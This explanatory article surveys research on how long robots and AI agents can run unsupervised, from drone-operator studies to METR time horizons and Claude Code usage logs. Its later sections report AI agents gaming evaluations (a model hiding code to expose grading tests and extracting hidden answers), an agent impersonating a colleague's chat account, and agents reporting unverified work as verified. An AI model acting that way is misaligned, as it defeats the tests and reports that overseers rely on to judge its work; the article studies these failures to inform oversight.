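Cummings and Mitchell measured such waits by having 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defences. The drones flew their routes by themselves. The operators changed the plan when something unexpected happened and, in most conditions, gave the commands to arm and fire. Each person did two half-hour sessions, with 7 unexpected events in the easier one and 13 in the harder one.

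The computer also gave operators one of four levels of help, with three people at each level. The lowest level was a table of times, and the next showed the same schedule as a coloured timeline. The third added warnings about busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Most of the waiting came from problems that nobody had noticed. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in queues and 82 seconds for waits during interactions. They made up 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. In the harder session, including waiting time reduced the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the level of help. The drop was smallest at the highest level, where the computer did the arming and firing, but drones still waited for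 someone to notice that their plans needed changing.

At the third level, operators received warnings about busy periods and became too absorbed in perfecting the schedule. They kept asking to move target times, and because the computer's suggestions sometimes fixed one conflict but created another, there was always more to do. Meanwhile, their drones waited unnoticed, and queues built up late in the session when several difficult problems arrived together.

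Cummings and Mitchell caution that the small number of participants limits how far the results generalise, and the comparison between levels of help is especially weak, with only three people at each level. They also had to infer inattention from behaviour. They counted a wait as unnoticed if a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing, but an operator who was thinking about that drone would look the same. The total waiting time is therefore more certain than the share due to each cause.

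### Does a measurement from one team carry over to another?

Crandall and Cummings (2007) put the rival formulas to the same test in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*. The formula with wait times had already appeared in a 2003 technical report. Twelve people guided teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots through a maze to collect objects. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a named city on a map of the United States, a stand-in for identifying something in a video image. After eight minutes the maze "blew up", destroying any robots still inside. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

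Teams of two robots collected just under eight objects on average. Teams of six and eight collected about three more but also lost more robots, and the best scores came from teams of four to six. A good formula should therefore give a fan-out of four to six, regardless of the team size used for the measurements.

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, give the average times in seconds. The last column follows from the other three:

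| Robots in team | Interaction time | Neglect time | Wait time | Share of each cycle spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.19 | 22.26 | 8.71 | 18% |
| 4 | 16.86 | 36.63 | 26.88 | 33% |
| 6 | 15.82 | 44.67 | 45.03 | 43% |
| 8 | 15.74 | 52.22 | 67.58 | 50% |

Interaction time hardly changed, which is reassuring given Olsen and Wood's results. Neglect time more than doubled, even though the robots and their software stayed the same. Crandall and Cummings measured neglect time from when the operator left a robot until it reached its goal or the operator stepped in again. Operators with only two robots often stepped in to correct routes that looked odd. Operators with eight had no time for this, and they also sent robots deeper into the maze, so the trips took longer. Neglect time therefore mostly reflected how busy the operator was, rather than what the robot could do without its operator,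 which it is supposed to describe.

The basic formula, 1 + NT/IT, has the same problem. It gave a fan-out of 2.45 using measurements from two-robot teams and 4.32 using those from eight-robot teams. (The averages in the table give 2.2 for the two-robot teams, so the published figure presumably comes from a different way of averaging.) Someone who tested only two robots would have concluded that a third was too many. Counting active robots, as Olsen and Wood did, gave a reasonable answer of about four for the eight-robot teams but too low a number for smaller teams, because the count can't exceed the team size.

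With wait times included, the formula gave similar answers for every team size, but they were too low. Cummings and Mitchell had offered it as an upper limit on what one person can control. The averages in the table give a limit between 1.6 and 1.8 robots, but people did best with four to six.

Queues explain part of the shortfall. Suppose the operator in the earlier example takes on a fifth robot. A full round now takes him 100 seconds, so each robot works for 60 seconds, waits for 20 and then gets a 20-second visit. The formula counts the wait as interaction time and gives 1 + 60/40 = 2.5, down from 4 with four robots. Yet the team gets as much done as before, because on average three robots are working in either case. The operator spends each robot's wait helping another robot, so that time isn't lost. Time is lost when he doesn't notice that a robot is waiting, because he isn't helping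 any robot then.

Crandall and Cummings also tried the 2005 method, which predicts performance for each team size and picks the best. Data from three of the team sizes gave a best size of 3, and data from the remaining one gave 5. They suspected that the problem was partly due to relying on averages, so they built a simulation that drew from the full spread of recorded behaviour. It included how robots performed with and without attention, how long operators took to choose a robot, and which robot they chose. The choice of robot matters because people picked the right one less often as teams grew.

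Averaged over 10,000 runs, the simulation came fairly close to the number of objects collected by the team that had supplied the data. For other team sizes, it got the trend right but somewhat underestimated the number collected, and its errors grew with the difference in size from the measured team. Predictions based on two-robot teams were the least reliable. This is probably because people work differently when they have more robots to supervise, so data from someone supervising two robots doesn't show how that person would supervise eight.

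Crandall and colleagues also used average performance to set their threshold, but they suggested that some applications might instead require 90% confidence that the robot won't fail. Measuring neglect time on that basis would take many more trials, because it depends on the few early failures.

### Robots that depend on each other

In all of these formulas, an operator who has finished with one robot is free to do something else. But when two robots push a box down a corridor together, the box turns or stands still if either one stops, however well the other is working. The operator can't attend to one robot and then ignore it for a minute, because he has to keep the two in step.

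Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh extended the neglect-time model to cover such cases. They divide a robot's neglect time into occupied time, when the operator is controlling other robots to coordinate them with this one, and free time, when he can do as he likes. Coordination demand is the occupied fraction:

coordination demand = occupied time / NT = 1 − free time / NT

Suppose robot A can run alone for 60 seconds, but the operator has to spend 24 of those seconds steering its partner, so the coordination demand is 0.4. That leaves 36 seconds for unrelated work, which is enough for one 20-second visit to another robot instead of the three that the basic formula would allow.

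In a test of coordination demand, 14 people used two robots to push a simulated box. When people drove both robots by hand, none managed any of the secondary task, so coordination demand was 1, the maximum. It was lower when they could send the robots to waypoints. When a weaker, three-wheeled robot replaced one of the pair, coordination demand for the remaining robot went up, because the two pushed unevenly and the operator had to correct them more often.

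Results were more mixed when the robots cooperated more loosely. Nineteen people searched simulated damaged buildings using three mapping robots without cameras and three camera robots that couldn't map. An operator could mark a victim only if a camera robot saw the person in an area that a mapping robot had already covered. Giving the mapping robots a scanner range of 20 metres instead of 5 raised their coordination demand, since each stretch of new map gave the camera robots more to inspect. But people also found more victims with the longer range. When software made each mapping robot follow a camera robot, the camera robots' coordination demand dropped sharply.

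The researchers had expected coordination demand to correlate with the number of victims found, but it did not. A low value can mean that the robots coordinate well by themselves or that the operator has forgotten some of them, as happened in several sessions. The measure shows how the operator's time is used, so judging whether it was used well also requires looking at the results.

### When an early visit does harm

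A robot swarm, a group of many simple robots that each react to their neighbours, can do better when its operator ignores it for a while, a possibility the discussion so far has left out. The swarm may need time to settle before a new command will do any good, so the operator can come back too early as well as too late. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) named this effect neglect benevolence in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*. They found evidence of it when people used a swarm to search for targets. The operators took advantage of it in different ways, which led to two equally successful strategies.

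Waiting before giving a robot a new command can save time, as a single robot on a straight track shows. Suppose its speed in metres per second is always a tenth of its distance from the goal in metres, so it slows down as it gets close. It has just set off for a goal 10 metres away when the operator decides that he wants it at the 5-metre mark. If he tells it immediately, it starts at half the speed and takes 39 seconds to get within 10 centimetres of the new goal. If he waits 7 seconds, the robot is passing the 5-metre mark on its way to the old goal, and a command given then stops it there, 32 seconds sooner.

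In general, if the operator gives the new command after *t* seconds and the swarm then needs *S*(*t*) seconds to reach the new goal, the total time is

total time = *t* + *S*(*t*).

Waiting helps as long as each second of delay shortens *S* by more than a second. The best time to intervene in a swarm is hard to guess, because a moment that suits one member may not suit its neighbours. Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) formally defined the effect in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that it exists for a class of linear systems (systems whose rate of change is a linear function of their state, like the robot on the track), and provided an algorithm for calculating the best time to intervene.

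Neglect time gives only the latest time at which an operator should return. For a swarm, the operator may also need an earliest time. A neglect curve doesn't supply this because it measures how the swarm performs on its current goal, not how quickly it could change to another. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) had people direct a swarm from one formation to another and compared their timing with the optimum. Participants learned to come close to the optimum, and displays showing the swarm's progress toward agreement could improve their performance.

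## How quickly does an AI agent's work go wrong when nobody checks it?

Crandall and colleagues could watch a robot's performance fall second by second while its operator was locked out. For AI agents, the closest thing to their neglect curve is a plot of success against task length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced this measure. It defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was around 110 minutes for o3, one of the best models at that point. The leading models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

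### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

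success(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the human working time, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 2 hours and *β* is 1, the agent succeeds on half of two-hour tasks, 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes.

This looks a lot like reading a neglect time from a neglect curve. The 80% horizon is much like the length of time the compass robot's operator could stay away if he wanted four in five runs to still be going when he returned.

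A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans, and METR states that it is not how long an agent can act autonomously. METR also counts only coherent pieces of work that can't easily be split up, so it treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An agent with a horizon of an hour or two might work through those problems for days, and its horizon would not measure how long it ran.

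### Turning human minutes into running time

Converting a horizon into a neglect time first requires knowing the agent's speed. If an agent has an 80% horizon of 60 minutes and works four times as fast as a person, it needs about 15 minutes for a task of that length. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than humans, but only on tasks they complete successfully. It publishes no exact times because they vary greatly with the agent's setup and the company that runs the model. A failing agent may take much longer than a successful one because it can keep repeating the same step.

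The human task times used in the conversion are also uncertain. METR's professionals come to each task with little or no background, like a new hire or a freelancer. A programmer who knows the project may need only 20 minutes for something that takes a newcomer an hour. If he gives an agent what he considers an hour's work, the task may be well over an hour on METR's scale.

Even with a reliable exchange rate, the curve would not show what happens during a run, because METR scores only the finished task. An agent that fails a 15-minute run gets the same score whether it went wrong in the first minute or the last. Using task lengths to estimate when an agent goes wrong within a run requires assuming that the first hour of a four-hour task is like a one-hour task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, calls this the prefix assumption and points out that it cannot be tested with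 METR's data, because they never include the same task at two lengths.

An experimenter could measure how quickly an agent's work goes wrong by stopping runs after 5, 10 and 20 minutes and grading the work as it stands. This grading would be harder than METR's because half-finished code often fails its tests even when the programmer is on the right track. The grader would have to judge whether the work can still succeed.

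### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, proposed a simple explanation for the shape of METR's curves. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, given that it hasn't failed yet. Success then declines like the radioactivity of a sample:

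success(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The 50% horizon *h* is the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of getting through one day's work has a 25% chance of getting through two days' work.

Ord reasons that a long task consists of many subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. The total risk is the same however the task is divided, whether an hour of work is treated as one piece or as six ten-minute pieces. If this is right, agents are also bad at recovering from mistakes, since otherwise they could fail a subtask and still complete the task.

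The model needs only one measured number, from which every other horizon follows. For a required success rate *p*,

horizon at *p* = *h* × ln(*p*) / ln(0.5)

which gives 0.32 of the half-life for 80%, about a seventh for 90% and about a seventieth for 99%.

In 2025, Ord compared this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. His model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which he considered close enough given the noise in the data. METR has since published horizons for more capable models. In *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, tdo (2025) gives both horizons for GPT-5. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, gives a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

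| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, half-life prediction | 80% horizon, METR | METR's 80% horizon as a share of the 50% one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min | at most 0.19 |

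The half-life prediction is too high every time, and for Opus 4.5 it is more than three times METR's figure. Someone who trusted it would give Opus 4.5 93-minute tasks and expect one failure in five. On METR's curve, the agent fails about one in three tasks of that length.

These four tests have weaknesses. METR reads both horizons from the same fitted curve, so an 80% horizon depends partly on the curve's assumed shape. METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting in March 2026, after first publishing the figures for the three older models. It regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so Mythos Preview has only a lower bound. Still, these errors would have to be large and in the same direction for Opus 4.5's true ratio to be 0.32.

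### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter to the half-life model:

success(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*)

Here *s* stretches the time scale and *k* describes how the hazard rate changes. The hazard is constant when *k* = 1, falls as the task goes on when *k* is below 1, and rises when *k* is above 1. Every model in the reanalysis had a *k* significantly below 1, mostly around 0.6, and the human professionals had about 0.37. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted this as evidence against his earlier hypothesis.

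With *k* = 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 15% of the 50% horizon instead of 32%. That is much closer to the figures for GPT-5 and Mythos Preview, but it still predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes for Opus 4.5, while METR's figure is 27 minutes. Ord found this puzzling and suspected there is too little data on any single model.

The choice of curve matters most to an operator who can accept very few failures. For Opus 4.5, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes. The type of curve METR uses, drawn through Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons, gives about 7 seconds, and a Weibull curve through the same two points gives 2 or 3 seconds. None of these numbers is reliable enough to plan around, because each comes from extending a curve far beyond the success rates used to fit it.

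Ord reports that METR's curve fits the full data slightly better than the Weibull, but the Weibull gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. He still slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, and he concludes that horizons at 99% are deeply uncertain.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and even a few faulty tasks would distort the result. For example, if two tasks in a hundred have a broken scoring script, no agent can reach 99% on the suite. METR expects high-reliability horizons to grow at about the same rate as the others because the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, but that rate is not much use to an operator who doesn't know the current 99% horizon.

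### Does an agent get safer as it goes on?

If the hazard rate falls over time, the operator should check early and, if all is well, wait longer before the next check. With a constant hazard rate, an hour of good work would be no reason to expect the next hour to go better.

METR's curve can't show which of these is true, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can also make the risk of failure appear to fall as tasks get longer. Suppose half of the tasks at every length are easy for the agent, with a half-life of 8 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. At one hour, the agent succeeds on 92% of the easy tasks and 25% of the hard ones, or 58% overall. At two hours, it succeeds on 84% of the easy tasks and 6% of the hard ones, or 45% overall. If all tasks had the same half-life, 58% success at one hour would imply 34% at two hours (58% squared). Overall success declines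 more slowly than that, even though the agent's risk of failure doesn't fall during any task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

METR's results suggest that an agent's reliability varies widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third, and gets mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every task, all six runs would succeed or all six would fail on only about one task in 32. A 50% horizon is therefore a poor guide to how the agent will do on a particular task. If the agent has done the same kind of job reliably before, an operator can probably leave it alone for longer than the average suggests, but there are other jobs of the same length where he shouldn't leave it alone at all.

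Zhao shows that repeated runs can, in principle, separate the two explanations. In the invented example, the chance that two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed is the average of 0.92² and 0.25², or 45%, which equals the success rate on two-hour tasks. The two rates must match when each task has a constant hazard, because two separate hours then carry the same risk as two consecutive ones. If the hazard rises within a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so two successful one-hour runs are more likely than one successful two-hour run. If the hazard falls, they are less likely.

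Zhao analyzed METR's data on individual runs in several hundred ways and found no evidence of a falling hazard in any of them. The leading models succeeded twice on the same task as often as they succeeded once on a task about 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. If the hazard were constant, the longer task would be twice as long, so the result points to a rising hazard.

The result depends on many assumptions. Runs launched together may share a technical fault, and the resulting agreement between them would look just like a rising hazard. Zhao therefore also compared runs from separate batches. The hazard still appeared to rise for all five leading models in METR's older data, but for only three of five in the newer data. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with real people, the hazard did not appear to rise for any of the ten leading models, even with all pairs of runs included.

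Another possible explanation, which involves no change during the run, is that a four-hour task is more than four times as hard for an agent as a one-hour task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty rises unevenly with human time. Tasks of 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI models as tasks of 30 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty climbs steadily. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The result also makes some 80% horizons look fragile. If an agent does about equally well on everything between 2 and 30 minutes, a small change in its success rate could move its 80% horizon from one end of that range to the other, and three of the four 80% horizons in the table fall in that range.

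Zhao concludes that answering the question will require experiments on the same task cut to several lengths. Until those are done, an operator has no good reason to check on an agent less often just because it has been running for a while.

### Errors that enter early and stay

Unlike pass-or-fail scores, logs of failed runs show where the trouble began. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, until the run ended after 22 minutes.

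To see how common this pattern is, Wang and colleagues traced the origin of the failure in 95 failed runs of six systems, most of which used several AI agents working together. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In an hour-long run, that would mean an error after about 11 minutes, followed by about 40 minutes of work built on it.

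In 72% of the failed runs, the log contained evidence of the error before the failure showed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In one run, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the result as verified. Something flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan but kept the false assumption that had spoiled the old one.

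A large caveat to these figures is that an AI model, Claude, did the annotation. People had already marked the step they considered decisive in the 88 runs, and Claude's choice was within one step of theirs in 59% of cases. The sample also contains only failures, so it leaves out runs in which an agent made an early mistake, corrected it and succeeded. The figures therefore don't show that agents never recover.

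A constant hazard rate fits these runs poorly, though not as poorly as it may seem. If half of an agent's runs fail at a constant hazard rate, the median error comes 42% of the way through a failed run, because fewer runs are left to fail later on. For the median to come at 18%, about 97% of all runs would have to fail. Errors therefore seem to cluster near the start, but some of this effect comes from how long the run continues after the error. If an agent makes a mistake and then spends 81 turns waiting for an answer, the mistake comes earlier as a share of the run.

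Early errors can be consistent with Zhao's evidence for a rising hazard. In most of the failures that Wang and colleagues studied, the error first damaged the agent's picture of its task, such as a plan or a list of facts. An agent has to get more things right when planning a four-hour task than a one-hour task, so it may be more likely to make a fatal mistake in the first ten minutes of the longer task. If so, the prefix assumption fails, and no conversion of human minutes into running minutes can turn a horizon into a neglect time.

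An agent's performance still seems fine to its user after the error. The same was true of the robot that drove at full speed into a dead end, but its user could see the map and often stepped in. An agent's user would have to read the plan or compare the agent's claims with the log. Checking the plan early could save most of a run, whereas a progress report may only repeat the agent's mistake. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan, a task description or a rule for stopping, and the agent would have repeated it.

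### What counts as success

All of these analyses take METR's verdict on each run as given. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) evaluated in June, the main difficulty was reaching that verdict. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defines cheating as any attempt to score better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

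METR normally counts cheating as failure, which puts the model's 50% horizon at about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the runs with cheating raises the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success raises the estimate above 270 hours. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though both use the same runs. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

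The compass robot's neglect time also depended on the threshold, but its operator understood the choice, because speed towards a target means the same thing at every threshold. Here the choice is about which runs count as work at all. Somebody who wants to know what a model could do might reasonably discard the runs in which it cheated, since an agent that took a forbidden shortcut might also have managed the task honestly. But if the user wants to leave the agent alone, he should count those runs as failures, because an agent that copies the expected answers hasn't written the working program he asked for.

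However, he might not find out if automatic tests are his only check. He would then get the result that corresponds to 270 hours, and the agent would look most trustworthy when its work is least useful. METR avoids this by using AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to find signs of cheating in the runs, and several people then review the suspicious ones. METR could therefore measure an unattended agent's performance only because people checked its work afterwards. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the rate may differ for users who word theirs differently.

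Even when agents don't cheat, their horizon is shorter under a stricter definition of success. A colleague might reject code that passes every automatic test. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on such tests.

### Longer tasks and real work

METR's update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, covers public models and their relevance to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR has added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment. For example, when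 METR asked them to design new tests for AI models, its staff considered none of the tests useful. For work like this, a horizon based on automatically scored tasks is a poor guide to when an operator should check the agent's work.

OpenAI's published success rates for its own research work are closer to what an operator needs. The Russian technology site iXBT reports them in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Without help, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, up from 23% in March. They completed 35% of the 4-to-8-hour tasks, up from 13%. If the hazard were constant, doubling the task length would have cut success from 46% to about 21%, so success again declined more slowly than a half-life predicts. As in METR's data, a mixture of easy and hard tasks could fully explain the slower decline.

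A success rate of 46% on tasks of a few hours is also far below what a 50% horizon of 16 hours would suggest. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate how long a task agents can handle in practice. He also found that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This second claim is weaker than the first, because OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. If they moved on to harder tasks, the horizon would seem to grow slowly even while the agents were getting much better.

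In OpenAI's data, agents' success rates differed more by type of work than between shorter and longer tasks. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored model training, and 25% when they wrote code for the systems that run finished models. Task length may explain some of that gap, since the two kinds of work may not take equally long. But an OpenAI researcher deciding how soon to check on an agent would probably learn more from the type of work than from how many hours it would take a person.

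## How long do deployed AI agents run before a person steps in?

A coding agent usually works for less than a minute at a time. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic found that the median turn in interactive Claude Code sessions lasted about 45 seconds. The median had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months.

The longest turns changed much more. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell to about 42 minutes. Anthropic suggests two possible reasons for the fall, neither of which would mean that the agent had become less capable: the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

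Anthropic makes Claude Code, so it could follow sessions from start to finish. But it timed only interactive sessions, leaving out jobs that run without a user at the keyboard, which may include the longest unattended runs. Anthropic measured turn lengths directly, but used Claude to infer things like why a user interrupted. For privacy reasons, its staff could not check those inferences by hand.

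### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

At the time of the study, Claude Code's default settings required users to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about 10 sessions. Anthropic explains that new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

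These figures compare different people as well as different amounts of experience. They include only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the publication date had averaged nearly five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, as Anthropic points out, and those would need more interruptions regardless of the user's experience.

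Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Claude judged which tasks were hard and which had succeeded. The number of interventions per session doesn't show how long the agent ran between them, because session length may have changed.

A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), counted actions instead of minutes in about 400,000 sessions. A typical session had about four turns, and each user message led to around 10 actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command. Users whom Claude rated as novices at the task got about 5 actions per message, while experts got about 12. With controls for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each of the four steps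 from novice to expert was still associated with 9% more actions. That compounds to about 40%, much less than the raw difference. Much of the gap seems to come from what experts work on, but some of it comes from how they direct the agent.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) provides an independent check, using almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to make their logs public. Claude Code's median turn was about 20 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. These developers are early adopters and differ from Anthropic's users as a whole, so the longer tail doesn't show that runs grew after February. But in both sources, nearly all turns are very short and a few last most of an hour.

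### Agents that companies have deployed

Claude Code users can decide when to step in as the work proceeds, but companies that build agents for their staff or customers often set a limit in advance. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people who build agents, conducted between July and October 2025. Sixty respondents with a system in use or on trial said how many steps it takes before a person intervenes. For 68% the number was at most ten, and for 47% it was fewer than five.

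Teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had set such limits because the problems were complex, the agents' plans were unpredictable and long runs were slow. In 16 of 20 case studies, the developers had also fixed the order of the agent's steps. For example, an agent that helped clinicians get insurance approval always looked up the patient's coverage, then reviewed medical necessity, then identified risks. Only one of the 20 agents could explore freely, and it did so in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't affect real systems.

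Builders set a ten-step limit according to how much risk they are willing to take, so the limit isn't evidence that the agent would fail on the eleventh step. Step counts also can't be converted into minutes, because one step may be a quick look-up and another a long computation. Pan and colleagues recruited respondents largely through their professional networks and events, and they advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

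People may be less involved when agents do harder tasks. Anthropic looked at agents that other companies build on Claude through its public interface, and found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. One likely reason for the difference is that a person can easily approve every step of a one-line edit but can hardly do so when an agent is writing a compiler.

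OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over the preceding six months, the company's researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person an estimated 4 to 8 hours. The agents may have run for much less time than that. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

The figure shows that a success rate can mislead an operator who plans to be away, because many of the successes may have had help. It doesn't measure when the first intervention came or whether the task would have failed without it, and it counts one small correction the same as five rescues.

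### Why run length isn't neglect time

A turn, unlike a neglect time, can end while the agent is still performing well. An agent that fixes a bug in 40 seconds and stops might have been able to work well for another hour on a larger task. The median turn is 45 seconds, so much of the data probably comes from turns that ended because the task was small.

One of Anthropic's models has a fast mode that generates output 2.5 times as quickly, which could shorten a 45-minute turn to as little as 18 minutes without changing the work. An agent can also split its work among subagents, which are other agents that it starts. Three subagents working in parallel for 10 minutes each do 30 minutes of work in a 10-minute turn.

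A person may also be paying attention during a turn. Anthropic doesn't list permission requests among the things that end a turn, so a long turn under manual approval may contain many check-ins. Even with auto-approval, the user may be watching. Experienced users interrupt more often, which suggests that some of them are.

Many turns end because the agent stops to consult the user. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for these stops in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common reason was offering a choice between approaches (35%), followed by collecting test results or diagnostic information (21%), clarifying a vague request (13%), asking for passwords or other access (12%) and getting approval (11%).

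Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model can tell, to some extent, when it is uncertain. The company adds that the questions may be unnecessary or poorly timed, and that product features such as a planning mode may cause some of them.

Baumann and colleagues found the opposite order, with users interrupting Claude Code in 4.5% of turns and the agent asking for clarification in only about 3%. The developers in the two studies may work differently, and the studies may not define a request for clarification the same way. Until somebody applies one definition to both sets of logs, it is unclear how far users can rely on the agent to stop when it should.

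An agent's question ends its neglect time if the user needs the work done by a deadline, but not if his concern is damage. An agent that asks for a password while the user is at lunch has done nothing wrong, but it makes no progress until he returns. The compass robot is in the same position when it stops at a tree.

### How to count the turns that went well

Pan and colleagues use a standard engineering definition of reliability, the probability of failure-free operation for a specified period in a specified environment. To calculate neglect time, we fix that probability and solve for the period. A log of real use can help estimate this period, but only if the analyst handles finished turns correctly.

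A finished turn is what statisticians call a censored observation. If a medical study ends while a patient is still alive, the researchers know that he survived at least that long, but not how much longer he will live. Likewise, an agent that finishes good work after 20 minutes has shown that it can run for at least 20 minutes. Here is an invented log of eight turns:

| Turn | Minutes | How it ended | Failure? |
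|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Agent finished | No |
| 2 | 5 | User interrupted to correct a mistake | Yes |
| 3 | 12 | Agent finished | No |
| 4 | 4 | Agent asked for a password | No |
| 5 | 20 | Agent finished | No |
| 6 | 9 | User interrupted to do the last step himself | No |
| 7 | 15 | User interrupted to correct a mistake | Yes |
| 8 | 33 | Agent finished | No |

Suppose the hazard rate is constant and call it *λ*. The likelihood of a turn that fails after *t* minutes is *λ*e^(−*λt*), and the likelihood of a turn that lasts *t* minutes without failing is e^(−*λt*). Multiplying these together for a log with *d* failures in *T* minutes of running gives *λ*^*d* × e^(−*λT*), which is largest when

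*λ* = *d* / *T*

The censored turns add to the total time *T* but not to the number of failures *d*. This log has 2 failures in 100 minutes, or one every 50 minutes on average. If a user wants four in five runs to still be going well when he returns, he could stay away for 50 × ln(1/0.8), or about 11 minutes.

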